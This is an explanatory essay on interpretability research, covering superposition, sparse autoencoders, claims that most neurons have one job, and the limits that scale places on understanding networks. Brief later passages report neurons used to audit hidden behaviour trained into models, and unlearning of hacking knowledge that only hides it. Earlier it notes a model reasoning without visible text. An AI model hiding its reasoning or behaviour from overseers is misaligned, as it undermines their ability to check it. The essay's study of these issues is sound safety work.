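A network's obvious components are its neurons, each of which combines many inputs into a single number called its activation. But a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's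 activations as combinations of a much larger set of features that mix concepts less.

These tools were often disappointing in practice. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear probe on a network's own activations detected harmful requests better than probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features, even on kinds of requests absent from the probes' training data. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". They now start from problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and judge their methods by measured results. Hausman's mechanic similarly looks for the fault a buyer cares about without trying to explain the whole engine.

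In a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that a very large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, because its behaviour arises from a huge number of weak interactions. They would rather study patterns spread across the whole network, just as psychologists study people without tracing every nerve cell. The persona selection model explains behaviour at about that level. Their argument is a strong objection to seeking a complete explanation but a weaker one to seeking a partial explanation, which can still be useful. For example, a navigator needs to know the Moon's distance to correct a sight of it, but doesn't need to know the rest of astronomy.

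Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, but now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less from what AI systems write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads only the text will miss more of what led to an action. The team also investigates incidents after they happen, and still does some basic research on how networks think and generalise.

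The pragmatic approach depends on feedback, which people can get only on problems they can already observe. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the original hopes for interpretability included anticipating the safety problems of powerful systems that nobody had built yet. Even if a probe catches today's harmful requests, researchers would need to know why it works to predict whether it will work on a very different system, or else wait until they can try it.

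The full explanation that many had given up on may be closer than they thought. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find the original examples at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both share. When he retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 percent.

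Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About another 7 percent have two related jobs. Many of the odd combinations seem to arise as a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and would seem unrelated to someone who hadn't seen the middle step. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what one regards as a single job.

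Other researchers have found related results with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown in January that neurons can describe a network's workings as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the network's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the name "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in only about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

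In the strongest tests so far, researchers used descriptions of neurons to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on the neurons of another Qwen model and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second AI system could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions also helped to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This tested the descriptions outside the data they came from, as Dan Friedman's team had done with its simplified networks, and here they still worked.

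A description with 95 percent accuracy against random text can still make a poor alarm if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and a judge using the description is right 95 percent of the time whether or not the neuron is active. In 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 percent of the alarms will be real.

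A network's size also makes it hard to understand, even if every neuron is readable. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92 percent of the activations they studied raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error and counted how many neurons 23 networks needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 percent in the smallest network to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest network has so many more neurons. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days without breaks to go through those the largest network needs for a single token.

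AI agents can read much faster than people, and Tigges and colleagues already rely on them. But people would then have to trust one AI system's account of another, and could check only a sample of it. Hausman's buyer also has to trust a mechanic, and can judge him by whether his earlier diagnoses were right. People can judge descriptions of neurons in a similar way, by testing many of their predictions on new text. It is much harder to check an account of what a whole system would do if it had more power.

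Other researchers remain doubtful. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best systems work. Both could be right even if most neurons have one clear job, because knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how they produce a decision together.

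Partial knowledge of neurons already has some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a company that only wants a filter should probably train the classifier. Neurons were more helpful to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour trained into a network. Shone and Dunlap also studied networks that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. These networks did badly on questions about hacking, as intended, but most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. The test scores were accurate, but someone who got around whatever was hiding the knowledge could still recover it.
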